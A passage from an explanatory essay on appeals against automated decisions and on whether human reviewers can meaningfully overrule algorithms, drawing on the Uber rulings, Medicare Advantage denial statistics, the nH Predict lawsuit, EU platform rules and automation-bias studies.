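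The Amsterdam Court of Appeal considered what counts as real human involvement in three linked judgments on 4 April 2023 about Uber and its competitor Ola. One concerned four drivers, three in Britain and one in Portugal, according to the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre. Uber had closed their accounts for alleged fraud. According to WageIndicator's March 2021 summary of the first ruling, Uber's software looked for suspicious behaviour, and two members of its risk team then had to agree before a driver lost an account.

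That appears to be a stronger check than the single caseworker in Ruth's office, and the lower court accepted it. The appeal court overturned that finding (Turner, 2023). Uber said its team in Kraków had investigated every case by hand, but the judges held that Uber had not shown this to be "much more than a purely symbolic act". According to WageIndicator's *April 2023* summary of the case, nobody had contacted the drivers personally or heard their side. The court also had no example of the team temporarily blocking an account and talking to the driver before deciding whether to close it permanently. It therefore treated the decisions as solely automated.

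Uber couldn't prove that the Kraków team had examined each case carefully, though perhaps it had. A company that wants to rely on its reviewers needs a record of what evidence they opened, whom they spoke to and how often they disagreed with the software.

Uber had to give the drivers the personal data behind the decisions, in a form that let them check whether it was accurate and lawfully used. One of the four drivers did not succeed, according to *Uber judgment*, a summary by the law firm BDK Advokati. *Leg het me nog één keer uit* (Metikoš, 2023) explains that, across the three cases, the court required the companies to disclose the factors in a decision and their relative weight, in enough detail for a driver to understand the reasons. The court also rejected trade secrets as a reason to withhold everything. In October 2023 a court found that Uber had not complied and imposed a penalty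 of €584,000, according to the EU agency Eurofound.

Metikoš calls the outcome a partial victory because the court limited this right to solely automated decisions. If Uber had proved that its reviewers played a real part in the decisions, the drivers would have had a weaker claim to learn about the software that flagged them. Austria's data protection authority took a broader view in 2020, granting such a request even though a person was involved in the decision. The broader view seems better for appeals, since a driver needs to know about a misleading fraud score whether or not somebody read it before closing the account.

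In 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber nearly €825 million for a different failing, a complete absence of human intervention. *Automated decisions*, by CNIL, the French regulator that worked on the case, says this applied to temporary suspensions for suspected fraud and to both temporary and permanent suspensions for low customer ratings. The events took place between 2018 and 2022. Uber replied that fraud suspensions were usually brief and that it had never automated permanent ones, the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre reports. Uber has said it will appeal, according to Kaamel's *Uber Fined Nearly €825 Million Over Automated Driver Deactivations*.

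### Deadline, remedy and fault report

Ruth's letter sets a deadline for her but none for the office, so her payslips could sit in a queue for three months without the office breaking its own rules. Some laws that entitle people to a review don't set a time limit for it either, so the office may have to set and publish its own. If the office hasn't continued her payment during the appeal, it could at least promise to restart the payment automatically if it misses that deadline.

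If Ruth wins, the office should pay what it owes her, correct the duplicate payroll entry, and remove the "possible undeclared income" label from her file. Otherwise, the model could flag her again in April because of the duplicate entry, and another caseworker who sees the label may treat her next change of address as suspicious. The office should also cover any late fee she owes her landlord because of the error.

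The reviewer then has to send the maintainer the incorrect data, the correct data and the model version, or the model will go on making the same error. Caputo proposes that agencies keep a dossier on every AI system they use, covering its purpose, evaluation, monitoring and versions. Fault reports from appeals would fit well there, where the next reviewer could see that the error was already known and wouldn't have to ask another claimant to prove it from the beginning.

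### Staffing the review desk

Suppose a larger agency makes 100,000 decisions a month. If 10% go against the claimant and 10% of those claimants appeal, it receives 1,000 appeals. At 45 minutes each, they take 750 hours. A full-time reviewer might have 120 hours a month for casework after leave, training and meetings, so the agency needs seven reviewers.

Now suppose it replaces a long form with a short one and puts a link in every letter, and the appeal rate triples.

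| | 10% appeal | 30% appeal |
|---|---|---|
| Appeals a month | 1,000 | 3,000 |
| Hours of review | 750 | 2,250 |
| Reviewers needed | 7 | 19 |

If the agency keeps only seven reviewers, they can decide 1,120 appeals a month, and the backlog grows by 1,880. After one month, a new appellant faces a wait of about seven weeks. After six months, the backlog is 11,280 cases, or roughly ten months' work. The manager could instead tell the team to clear every appeal as it arrives, which leaves just under 17 minutes for each. Reviewers will then probably look at the score and the label without opening the payroll entries. If the agency doesn't hire more people, an easier form can make the reviews worse.

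The agency can also reduce the work. Suppose 600 of the 3,000 appeals come from duplicate payroll entries. If reviewers know about the fault and can confirm each case in five minutes, they save 400 hours a month, more than three people's casework. If the maintainer fixes the fault, those appeals never arise. At a 30% appeal rate, 600 appeals suggest about 2,000 wrong decisions, so the fix would also protect about 1,400 people a month who would not have appealed.

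## How often do people appeal, and how often do they win?

The most detailed public figures on appeals come from American health insurance. About 33 million people, most of them over 65, belong to Medicare Advantage, a version of the public Medicare programme that private insurers run. Nearly all of them need the insurer's approval, called prior authorisation, before certain kinds of care, such as chemotherapy or a hospital stay.

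According to KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), insurers fully or partly denied 4.1 million requests in 2024. Patients and their doctors appealed 11.5% of these denials, and the insurers fully or partly reversed 80.7% of the denials they reconsidered. KFF, a health policy research organisation, takes the numbers from reports insurers must send to the government.

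The count includes every denial, whether it came from a doctor with a paper file or from a process that relied heavily on software, and insurers don't have to report which. A bill before Congress would require Medicare Advantage plans to publish how many requests they approve or deny using technology such as AI. Until a bill like this passes, the figures can only show how denials in general fare on appeal.

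### Why the figure for 2025 is lower

KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) gives a reversal rate of 67% for 2025. KFF calculated this rate differently from the 2024 rate, which was almost 14 points higher, so the difference may not reflect a real decline.

The 2024 figure covers urgent and routine requests at all Medicare Advantage insurers. It comes from counts, so every appeal has the same weight. The 2025 figure comes from percentages that a new rule required insurers to post on their websites. KFF collected these from the six largest insurers, for plans with 69% of all members. It used only routine requests because most insurers published no appeal results for urgent ones. Insurers didn't have to report how many appeals they had received, so KFF weighted each insurer by its number of members.

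The weighting can change the result a great deal. Suppose one insurer has 10 million members, receives 10,000 appeals and reverses the denial in 40% of them. Another has 2 million members, receives 100,000 appeals and reverses the denial in 90%. The combined reversal rate is 85% if every appeal counts equally, but 48% if KFF weights the insurers by members. Real insurers' reversal rates differ by about as much. In 2025, Kaiser Permanente reversed 40% of appealed denials and Centene reversed more than 90%.

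Weighting the average by members probably also helps explain why the denial rate appears to have risen from 7.7% to 12%. UnitedHealth denies an unusually high share of requests. It has more members than any other insurer but received only one request per member in 2024, compared with three at Elevance, so it has more influence on an average weighted by members than on one weighted by requests.

### The denials that nobody appealed

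If people appealed 11.5% of the 4.1 million denials in 2024, insurers received about 470,000 appeals. They reversed about 380,000 of those denials and upheld about 90,000. Nobody appealed the other 3.6 million or so, though some doctors probably sent in a new request with better paperwork instead.

The error rate among the 3.6 million denials that nobody appealed is probably lower than 80.7%, because the people who appeal are not a random selection. A doctor's office with limited time will appeal the denials it expects to have overturned, and a patient who suspects that the insurer was right has little reason to appeal. Applying the 80.7% to all 3.6 million would give 2.9 million wrongful denials, which is probably too high, but nobody knows by how much. Some patients with strong cases don't appeal either, because they are too ill or they pay for the treatment themselves.

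Even if every reversal corrected a mistake and every denial upheld on appeal was right, insurers could have been wrong in anywhere from 9% to 98% of all denials. The share is 9% if none of the unappealed denials were wrong and 98% if all of them were. Appeal statistics alone can't narrow that range.

KFF's data give mixed evidence on whether people with winnable cases fail to appeal. The share of denials that people appealed rose from 7.5% in 2019 to 11.5% in 2024, yet insurers still reversed more than eight in ten of those appealed. If doctors had already been appealing all the best cases in 2019, the additional appeals should have been weaker and the reversal rate should have dropped. The continued high rate suggests that plenty of people with winnable cases still don't appeal, although the mix of treatments may also have changed.

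In traditional Medicare, which the government runs itself, people seem more inclined to pick their strongest cases to appeal. In 2022 they appealed 1.5% of denials for certain medical equipment and won 64% of those appeals. They appealed 20% of denials for non-emergency ambulance transport and won 26%. But appeals over hospital outpatient services were both less common and less successful than those over ambulances, which doesn't fit the pattern.

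A reversal also doesn't necessarily mean the denial was a mistake. KFF notes that the original request may have lacked the documents needed to justify the treatment. In that case, both the denial and the later approval could have been correct given the documents the insurer had at the time.

The reviewer's incentives also affect how often appeals succeed. When a Medicare Advantage insurer upholds its own denial, the case automatically goes to an independent reviewer. The health department's inspector general has suggested that this encourages insurers to look more closely at the first appeal. In 2025, Medicaid plans run by private insurers reversed 47% of appealed denials, and individual plans sold on the federal Marketplace reversed 43%. Neither type of plan has the automatic second review. They may be more willing to uphold wrong denials, so their lower reversal rates don't show that they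 made more correct decisions in the first place than Medicare Advantage insurers.

### How to find the true error rate

An organisation can find out how often it is wrong by re-examining a random sample of decisions, whether or not anybody appealed them. For the 3.6 million untested denials, it might work like this:

1. Draw 1,000 cases at random.
2. Ask the patients' doctors for the full medical records, including anything missing from the original request.
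3. Mix in some requests that the insurer approved, and give all of the cases to reviewers who had no part in the decisions and can't see the results.
4. Record separately whether the decision was reasonable on the original papers and whether the patient in fact qualified.

Suppose the reviewers find that 250 of the 1,000 patients qualified for the treatment. The estimated error rate is then 25%, plus or minus about 2.7 percentage points. At that rate, 3.6 million denials would include about 900,000 mistakes. Adding the 380,000 reversals gives nearly 1.3 million wrong denials, or 31% of the total. A sample of 1,000 would estimate the error rate almost as precisely for 36 million denials, so a large organisation has little excuse for not reviewing one.

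Like the benefits agency's 1,000 appeals, this would occupy about seven reviewers for a month, or more if the medical files are long. Reviewers will sometimes disagree about whether a patient qualified, so two of them should look at some of the same cases. The insurer would also have to decide what it owes the 250 people, some of whom will have recovered, paid for their own care or died.

If the insurer's log showed which denials an AI tool had influenced, the insurer could sample those and the rest separately. The tool might have handled harder cases, so the insurer should compare similar treatments and patients. Approved requests matter too, because hardly anybody appeals a mistake in their own favour. A tool that denied fewer people might only be approving more treatment that patients don't need.

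Ruth's office could do this on a smaller scale. Suppose 400 suspensions go unchallenged in March, including those of her 26 colleagues who didn't appeal. A random check of 50 would include about three of those colleagues, and that would probably be enough for someone to notice the duplicate payroll entries.

### Nursing care after a hospital stay

The reversal rate is especially high for skilled nursing facilities, where patients recover after leaving hospital. *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (HHS OIG, 2026), an inspector general's report, examined requests for admission to these facilities in June 2024. It covered 19 companies that together insured about 86% of Medicare Advantage members. The companies denied 12% of requests, with rates ranging from 0.4% to 23%, according to a summary by PALTmed (2026), an association for clinicians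 in this field. People appealed 18% of the denials, and the companies reversed 95% of the appealed denials.

Appeals succeeded less often for other kinds of care after a hospital stay. According to the AHA, a hospital trade body, a companion report found that companies reversed 43% of denials for inpatient rehabilitation and 36% for long-term care hospitals on appeal.

| Denials covered | Share appealed | Share of appeals that succeeded | Source |
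|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare Advantage, all requests, 2024 | 11.5% | 80.7% | KFF |
| Medicare Advantage, six largest insurers, routine requests, 2025 | Not published | 67% | KFF |
| Medicaid managed care, large insurers, routine requests, 2025 | Not published | 47% | KFF |
| Federal Marketplace, large insurers, routine requests, 2025 | Not published | 43% | KFF |
| Traditional Medicare, 2022 | 6.4% | 28.7% | KFF |
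| Medicare Advantage, nursing facility admissions, June 2024 | 18% | 95% | PALTmed |

If a company reverses 95% of the denials that people appeal, it probably got more than a few of the others wrong too. The companies could learn a lot by reviewing a random sample of the 82% of denials that nobody appealed.

### The nH Predict lawsuit

The best-known lawsuit over AI and insurance denials, *Estate of Gene B. Lokken v. UnitedHealth Group*, also concerns care in nursing facilities. Lokken was 91 when he broke his leg and ankle in 2022. UnitedHealthcare, his Medicare Advantage insurer, paid for his rehabilitation for about 19 days and then stopped. His family paid for nearly a year of further care until he died, according to *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New* in HEALTH CARE un-covered, a newsletter critical of the industry.

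The families who sued in November 2023 allege that UnitedHealth used a tool called nH Predict in place of doctors to decide when to stop paying. The tool estimates how long a patient will need to stay by comparing them with about six million earlier patients. It comes from naviHealth, which UnitedHealth bought in 2020. The newsletter reports that internal documents show naviHealth set a 2023 target of keeping stays within 1% of the tool's estimate, and that staff who missed it risked discipline.

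News stories often repeat the complaint's claim that the tool has a "90% error rate". The figure is the share of appealed denials that UnitedHealth reversed, and the complaint also alleges that only about 0.2% of patients appeal. On those numbers, 100,000 denials would lead to 200 appeals and 180 reversals. The figures don't show how many of the other 99,800 denials were wrong. The KFF figures have the same problem, but here the group who appealed is much smaller and so probably even less typical.

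UnitedHealth gives a very different account in *Defendants’ Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs’ Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026). It describes nH Predict as a planning tool that estimates the length of a stay, how much a patient may recover, and what help they will need at home. About 2,000 care coordinators, mostly nurses and therapists by background, can approve care but can't deny it. If they can't tell whether a patient still qualifies, they pass the case to one of about 122 doctors, who decides from the patient's records without relying on the tool.

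Even on this account, the tool has some influence. Coordinators use it to help schedule reviews of whether a patient still qualifies, although UnitedHealth says they choose the final dates themselves. A patient with an estimate of 15 days might therefore be reviewed sooner than one with an estimate of 30 days, and a doctor may end the payments at each review. Even if the doctor ignored the estimate, it would still have affected when the review took place.

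The inspector general's report found that insurers reversed 97% of the appealed nursing facility denials that naviHealth had processed, as HEALTH CARE un-covered points out. Those denials were for admission requests in June 2024, and the reversals show that something was wrong with naviHealth's decisions. But UnitedHealth Group says that its coordinators stopped using nH Predict for such requests in May 2023, and that its doctors never relied on it to deny them. If that is true, the 97% doesn't measure nH Predict's errors, so it may not support the families.

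#### The rulings so far

Medicare patients normally have to finish the programme's appeals process before they can go to court. In February 2025 Judge John Tunheim excused the families from that requirement. Without that exemption, only the few patients who complete every stage of appeal might have been able to challenge the system behind the denials.

He also dismissed five of the seven claims because federal Medicare law overrides them. The claims for breach of contract and for breach of the duty of good faith that goes with a contract survived. UnitedHealth stated in its plan documents that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would decide claims, and the surviving claims depend on whether it kept that promise. The families could therefore win without proving that any patient should have stayed longer, and the denials may have been medically wrong even if the families lose.

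The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (March 2026) required UnitedHealth to hand over documents going back to January 2017. They include records of how nH Predict works, what its developers wanted it to do, and whether they designed it to replace doctors' judgement. They also cover how UnitedHealth evaluated, paid and disciplined the staff who make recommendations about care, and what its internal AI review board concluded about the tool. If a coordinator's bonus or job depended on staying close to the tool's estimate, these records should show it.

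The families will not get the source code, data or rules behind the tool, because Magistrate Judge Shannon Elkins accepted that these are irrelevant to a contract claim. That seems reasonable for a case about who made the decisions, but it means the trial is unlikely to establish how accurate the tool's estimates are.

Elkins also cited a Senate investigation, which found that UnitedHealth's denial rate for post-hospital care more than doubled after the company began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. Because it started using both on the same day, 1 July, the increase could have come from the tool, from naviHealth's stricter reviewers or from both. The earlier documents may help to separate the two effects.

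No court has decided whether the allegations are true. UnitedHealth calls the central one false in *Defendants’ Motion to Amend* (2026), which also notes that by August 2026 nobody had given a deposition and the families had not yet asked the court to let them represent other patients. In May the court set a deadline of 31 December for that request and expected the case to be ready for trial around 6 December 2027, more than five years after Lokken's fall (*Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order*, 2026). Those dates may change. The court's *Minute Entry* (2026) records that on 1 September Elkins let UnitedHealth add a new defence, gave the families until 14 October to disclose their experts, and told both sides to propose new deadlines.

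### Online platforms

The EU's Digital Services Act gives people two much quicker ways to challenge a decision by an online platform. If a platform removes or hides a user's post or suspends their account, Article 20 gives the user at least six months to complain to the platform, free of charge. Qualified staff must supervise the answer, so the platform can't leave it entirely to software. The smallest companies are generally exempt.

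Under Article 21, the user can take the dispute to an independent body certified by a national regulator. This costs the user little or nothing, and if the user wins, the platform pays the body's fees. The body should normally decide within 90 days. Its decision does not bind the platform, so a user can win and still not get the post back.

Platforms must publish how many complaints they receive and how many decisions they reverse. These numbers are hard to compare with the insurance figures, mainly because complaining about a deleted post takes much less effort. Suppose a platform removes 100,000 posts, 10,000 of them wrongly, and its reviewers always reach the right answer.

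| | Complaint takes an hour | Complaint takes one tap |
|---|---|---|
| Complaints about wrong removals | 500 | 5,000 |
| Complaints about correct removals | 100 | 15,000 |
| Share reversed | 83% | 25% |
| Mistakes left uncorrected | 9,500 | 5,000 |

The platform makes the same number of mistakes with either form. The easier form corrects ten times as many of them, but its reversal rate is 25% rather than 83% because many more people with weak cases complain. A regulator who looked only at the reversal rate might well prefer the harder form, even though it is the worse system.

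Article 20 also lets people complain when a platform decides to leave up something they reported, such as a threat. Health insurance has no equivalent, since people don't appeal the approval of a stranger's operation. A platform's complaint total therefore combines people who think it removes too much with people who think it removes too little, and it would help if platforms reported the two groups separately.

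Results from the independent bodies need even more careful interpretation. These cases come from users who have already lost once and are willing to continue, so they have been selected twice. The outcome can also depend on whether the platform cooperates. If it doesn't send the disputed post and the body decides for the user by default, the case is counted as a reversal even though nobody has judged whether the post broke the rules.

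The act does require something closer to the true error rate. Under Article 15, platforms that use automated moderation must publish indicators of its accuracy and possible rate of error, but the article doesn't say how to measure these. Complaint figures alone would leave out every wrongly removed post whose author didn't complain, so a random sample of removals would give a much better estimate.

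### Account bans at AI companies

AI companies also close accounts, for example when they suspect fraud or an attempt to misuse a model. A banned customer may lose years of saved work, and a small business that built its product on the model may have to stop trading until it finds another supplier.

Article 20 of the EU's Digital Services Act probably does not help customers banned from a chatbot. It applies to online platforms, which store users' material and make it available to the public, whereas a chatbot mostly answers one person in private. If software alone imposed the ban and the consequences are serious enough, Article 22 of the GDPR may give the customer a right to human review. Otherwise, customers depend largely on whatever appeal the company chooses to offer.

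The statistics for such bans would be particularly easy to misread, because appeals from fraud rings could obscure the results for ordinary customers. Suppose a company bans 500,000 accounts in six months, receives 20,000 appeals and reverses 600 bans. Only 4% of bans led to an appeal and 3% of appeals succeeded, but these low rates wouldn't show that the company rarely makes mistakes. Perhaps 450,000 of the accounts belonged to a few fraud rings that had registered them in bulk. Most of the rings would never appeal, and one that did might send thousands of identical requests.

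The company could publish separate figures for accounts with a payment history and for bans that a person reviewed beforehand. It could also re-examine a random sample of bans in each group. Re-examining a ban is harder than checking a benefit claim because there may be no payslip or medical record to check it against. A security researcher and a criminal can send a model very similar requests, so the reviewer may have to ask the customer what they were doing. If reviewers see only the flagged messages, the reversal rate may be low because they lack other evidence, but it would look like proof that the software was right.

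## Can a human reviewer really overrule the system?

Ruth's caseworker could have dismissed the flag on her claim, but nothing on the screen showed that the flag was wrong. Besides permission to disagree, a reviewer needs enough information to judge the output, enough time to look at it, and an employer who won't punish disagreement. Article 14 of the EU AI Act mainly concerns how providers design the system, and reviewers may still lack the time or confidence to use the override a provider builds.

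The EDPS uses a slightly different list, by Sterz and colleagues (2024). It says an operator needs a means of intervening, relevant information, agency and "fitting intentions", which roughly means wanting to protect the people affected. The EDPS discusses time and fear of the consequences separately, as matters for the organisation to get right.

### The four conditions

An organisation can consult people without giving them any authority. In 2020 Ofqual, the UK exams regulator, used an algorithm to standardise students' grades, and about 40% of students got lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual had set up an external advisory group, but the EDPS notes that the group had no power to change how Ofqual applied the algorithm.

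The caseworker needed to see the two payroll entries. The EDPS recommends that systems display a confidence score, but that would not have replaced the entries, because a model that receives wrong data can give a wrong answer a high score. An explanation of the model's reasoning can also make reviewers less accurate. In a 2021 experiment that the EDPS describes, 220 clinicians chose antidepressants for patients based on short case descriptions, some of which came with a model's recommendation and various kinds of explanation. The clinicians' choices were significantly less accurate when the recommendation was wrong and came with a limited but easily understood explanation.

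The time a reviewer needs depends on the question. A reviewer can confirm at a glance that a photograph shows a person driving, but needs longer to decide whether the driver is committing an offence. Content moderators at social media companies' subcontractors often have only seconds to decide whether a flagged post is harmful.

Staff may also have reasons not to object to the system's decisions. Between 2016 and 2019, Australia's Robodebt scheme compared the income that welfare recipients had reported with their tax records, and often issued a debt notice if the two differed. Staff could in theory have stopped a wrong notice, but many processed notices without a proper review, partly because performance targets prioritized the number of notices over their accuracy. The families in the nH Predict case allege that staff there faced similar pressure.

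Following the system can be risky for staff too. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) describes how Detroit police arrested a man solely because of a facial recognition match that was clearly wrong. The police chief blamed "sloppy" investigators, two of whom faced discipline, and insisted that facial recognition hadn't failed, though he had also admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. If staff expect blame both for overriding a correct match and for following a wrong one, they will probably do whatever they think their manager would prefer.

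### Poland's job centres

Polish job centres gave their staff the authority to override an algorithm but made that authority hard to use. *Politics and algorithmic articulation of law* (Sztandar-Sztanderska and Mazur, 2025) explains that the centres used the algorithm from 2014 to 2019 to sort unemployed people into three groups with different rights to help. The software calculated each person's "profile" from 24 items, eight from existing records and sixteen that a counsellor filled in during an interview. About a third of people were assigned the third profile, and most job centres had almost nothing to offer them.

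A counsellor who disagreed with the result could change it. According to Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, in *Changing social citizenship through information technology*, ministry figures from 2015 show that counsellors did so in 0.58% of cases. Yet 49.3% of counsellors had used the option at least once, so about half knew how to override the system and had been willing to do it.

Lack of time was one reason. In December 2014 the average interview took 5.2 minutes, which left about 20 seconds for each of the sixteen questions, and in 2015 most interviews took four minutes or less. One short-staffed office saw 60 to 70 people a day for about seven minutes each, or seven to eight hours of interviews without a break. Changing a profile took longer than accepting it because the counsellor had to type a justification.

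The ministry could check the counsellor's justification, and the software displayed a reminder that it registered every change, which counsellors could reasonably have read as a warning. AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* reports that staff feared repercussions from their supervisors if somebody later questioned a decision. The EDPS adds that some local managers discouraged or banned overrides because they feared scrutiny from higher authorities. The job centres belonged to local government, so the ministry had no direct authority over them, and the software was one of the few ways it could influence them.

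However, the 0.58% figure leaves out much of the disagreement. Counsellors used their judgement earlier, when they turned a person's answers into the software's fixed options. The question about obstacles to finding work had 22 options, and homelessness was not one of them. One counsellor told Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska that she ticked "too much competition" if she thought employers were rejecting a person for having no address. Another approach was to make sure a homeless person ended up in the third profile whatever the score.

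*When a Human Says “No” to a Computer* (2022), by the same researchers, found that staff were critical of the algorithm but reluctant to override it, and that some worked around it without openly correcting it. A counsellor who chose her answers to produce a particular profile had in effect overruled the system, but the ministry's figures would count her as agreeing with it. Such a workaround may help the person being profiled or harm them, for example by putting a homeless person in the group that gets no help. Either way, the person can't see which answers the counsellor ticked, and the maintainer never learns that the list of options is inadequate.

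### What an override rate can show

An external audit cited by the EDPS found that police officers in Spain followed the recommendations of VioGén, a system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, in 95% of cases. The officers may have deferred to the system, or the system may usually have been right.

Suppose three benefits offices each review 1,000 flags and dismiss ten. In the first office, ten flags were wrong and the staff dismissed all of them. In the second, 200 were wrong and the staff dismissed ten of those. In the third, 200 were wrong, but the staff dismissed ten correct flags instead. All three offices report a 1% override rate, even though review removed every error in the first office and added ten in the third.

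Even so, some regulators treat frequent agreement as a warning sign. Green notes that guidance from the EU and UK data protection authorities suggests a decision may count as solely automated if people agree with the system too often. He objects that an algorithm that needs frequent overrides should be improved or withdrawn. A manager could also easily meet a target for overrides dishonestly by telling staff to reject one output in ten.

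The override rate is still worth recording because changes in it can point to a problem. If a caseworker dismisses 8% of flags in March and 1% in April, after the office halves the time for each case, the manager should find out why. The manager should also look into it when two caseworkers with similar cases have very different rates. But to learn whether staff are overriding the right flags, the office has to re-examine a random sample of both confirmed and dismissed flags.

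### How people respond to wrong advice

Researchers have tested automation bias more directly by deliberately giving people wrong advice. They distinguish omission errors, in which somebody misses a problem because the system raised no alert, from commission errors, in which somebody follows wrong advice despite evidence against it. If Ruth's caseworker had seen the duplicate payroll entries and still confirmed the flag, that would have been a commission error.

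Experts make these errors too. In a 2023 study in *Radiology*, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms, each with an AI suggestion on BI-RADS, the standard scale for reporting how suspicious a mammogram looks. When the suggestion was wrong, the radiologists' accuracy fell significantly, and the EDPS reports that this happened at every level of experience. The finding covers only wrong suggestions, and in a clinic the AI might be right often enough for radiologists to do better with it than without it.

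The European Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC) tested whether reviewers would protect people from discrimination, in experiments with 1,400 professionals on human resources and lending decisions. Some participants saw AI recommendations and others did not. Of the two AI systems used, only one was designed to reduce bias. Participants were no more inclined to follow the fair recommendations than the unfair ones, and tended to put the company's interests ahead of fairness, whether or not those interests were explicit. If that holds in real workplaces, an employer that wants fair decisions should focus more on which system it buys than on telling managers to watch for bias. The finding also suggests that Sterz and colleagues were right to include intentions on their list.

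Officers in London who checked matches from a live facial recognition system also seem to have trusted it too much. According to a study that Green cites, they judged matches to be correct three times as often as they actually were.

But there is some evidence that officials follow an algorithm selectively, when it confirms what they already suspected. A caseworker who believes that claimants often hide their earnings, for example, would find the label "possible undeclared income" especially convincing. *Automation Bias and Procedural Fairness* (Zerilli, Goñi and Masetti Placci, 2024) reports this evidence, drawing on 35 systematic reviews of AI in government. The three researchers were surprised by how little of this literature dealt with automation bias.

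Zerilli and colleagues also found that some officials use an algorithm despite having misgivings about it, while others trust it but don't use it. In an official evaluation in Poland, 44% of local job centres described profiling as useless in their daily work, according to AlgorithmWatch, yet staff hardly ever changed a profile. An organisation therefore can't judge its reviewers' independence by asking them what they think of the software.

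### Overrides that do harm, and overrides that help

American courts use risk assessments to help decide whether to release a defendant before trial. Judges depart from them fairly often, and Green argues that these departures are typically harmful. In several places, judges frequently overrode recommendations to release defendants, which increased detention. Judges also often treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score, so introducing the assessments widened racial disparities.

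It is harder to say how many of these overrides were mistakes, because nobody finds out what a detained person would have done if released. Green acknowledges that a judge may also have to consider things the assessment leaves out. Neither point does much to excuse harsher treatment of Black defendants with the same score.

Child-welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, appear to have done better. They decide which reports to investigate with help from a tool that predicts how likely a child is to be removed from home within two years because of abuse or neglect. Green cites an evaluation by De-Arteaga and colleagues (2020), which found that staff were able to override many of the tool's errors. The county has required a written justification and a supervisor's approval for overrides, so a written justification requirement alone is unlikely to explain why Polish counsellors changed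 so few profiles.

The Allegheny staff may have succeeded because they had information the tool lacked, such as what a caller had just told them. HMRC's experienced staff had a similar advantage when they checked travel matches against payroll records. A reviewer who has only the model's own data must try to predict better than the model, often without knowing how it works. Green argues that judging an algorithm's prediction is harder than making one's own. Ruth's caseworker had an easier task because they only needed to notice two identical wage entries for one person in the same month.

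### When a reviewer does more good than harm

A reviewer who catches many errors can still make the results worse by overturning correct outputs. Suppose a system produces 1,000 outputs, of which 100 are wrong, and a reviewer corrects 60 of those. If the reviewer also overturns more than 60 of the 900 correct outputs, the number of errors rises.

| Correct outputs overturned | Errors corrected | Errors introduced | Net effect | Wrong decisions at the end |
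|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (no reviewer) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| 5% of 900 | 60 | 45 | 15 fewer errors | 85 |
| 10% of 900 | 60 | 90 | 30 more errors | 130 |

More generally, let e be the share of N outputs that are wrong, h the share of wrong outputs that the reviewer corrects, and f the share of correct outputs that the reviewer overturns. The reviewer then reduces the number of errors by N × [eh − (1 − e)f]. In this example, the reviewer introduces as many errors as they correct when f is 0.06 ÷ 0.9, or about 6.7%.

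The break-even point gets lower as the system improves. Suppose a new version makes only 20 errors in 1,000 outputs. A reviewer who still catches 60% of them makes 12 corrections, but introduces 49 errors by overturning 5% of the 980 correct outputs. This reviewer now does more harm than good, despite having helped with the old version and working just as carefully. An office should therefore test its reviewers again after a major upgrade.

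Zerilli and colleagues recommend that where a system performs substantially better than people, organisations should effectively bar staff from interfering with its output. The arithmetic supports them only if all errors are equally serious. Suppose the 1,000 outputs are flags for suspension. The less careful reviewer in the table saves 60 eligible households from losing their payments and lets 90 ineligible households keep collecting them. If a wrongful suspension does twice as much harm as a wrongful payment, the reviewer prevents harm equal to 120 wrongful payments and allows 90, so the office should keep the reviewer. The harm prevented equals the harm allowed when a wrongful suspension is one and a half times as bad as a wrongful payment.

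Removing the reviewer may also break the law. Zerilli and colleagues themselves warn that British officials who follow an algorithm uncritically may be unlawfully giving up discretion that Parliament gave them. They propose leaving calculation to the software and judgement to the official. In Ruth's office, the software could search for claimants with two employers, and the caseworker could decide whether the two entries really show two jobs, which is a question a person can answer. Nobody would have to correct the search by hand.

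### Green's case for evidence first

Oversight policies seldom require this kind of evidence. Green surveyed 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents on government algorithms. Twenty restrict fully automated decisions, 14 emphasise human discretion, and seven require human involvement to be "meaningful". None of the seven defines that word precisely, but they generally call for reviewers who can override the algorithm, understand it, and consider all the relevant information.

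Green concludes that most of the evidence suggests people can't do what human oversight policies expect of them. Judges already have the authority to override risk assessments and often use it badly. Explanations can increase people's trust in wrong recommendations, and automation bias persists even after training and explicit instructions to check the system.

Green is more worried that promising human oversight lets an agency advertise an algorithm as more accurate than its staff, then answer critics by saying that the staff will catch its mistakes. If something goes wrong, the agency can blame the person who signed off on the decision. His main example is *State v. Loomis* (2016), in which Wisconsin's Supreme Court let judges consider a risk assessment called COMPAS at sentencing as long as they kept their discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence because the trial court would have imposed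 the same one without the score. Green argues that if a score can't change any sentence, there is no reason to use it, and if it can, the court should have asked whether the score was accurate and fair enough.

Green proposes that an agency justify an algorithm in writing before adopting it. The agency would have to show that the use is acceptable in principle, that the decision doesn't depend too heavily on individual discretion, and that the algorithm has passed rigorous tests. If it intends to rely on human oversight, it would also need evidence that the oversight works. Green suggests experimenting first with members of the public, who are cheaper to recruit, then with the professionals who will use the system, and continuing to monitor after launch. The public or an elected body would then have to approve the plan. One of his models is Cambridge, Massachusetts, where city departments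 need the council's approval before they use surveillance technology.

This puts the burden of proof in the right place, but an experiment may not reproduce the conditions that matter most. Polish counsellors might have done very well in an experiment that gave them a quiet room and half an hour for each case. An agency should also run a trial in a working office with the usual caseload and targets, and the algorithm's output should not affect anyone's payment until the results are in.

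The trial should compare staff working alone, the system working alone, and the two together. Without results for staff alone, an agency might reject a flawed algorithm in favour of staff who make more mistakes. Without results for the system alone, it might keep reviewers who only add errors. A small council probably can't afford such a trial, but the provider could run one with several customers and publish the results. Each council would still have to check that its own staff get as much time and information as the staff in the trial did.

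### Aids for reviewers

#### Judging before seeing the output

One well-supported way to help reviewers is to have them record their own view before they see the system's. Some radiologists already work this way with AI. Green cites two studies in which prompts of this kind improved the decisions people made with algorithms. The method also leaves a record of independent judgement, which would help an employer under one of the tests Colorado has considered.

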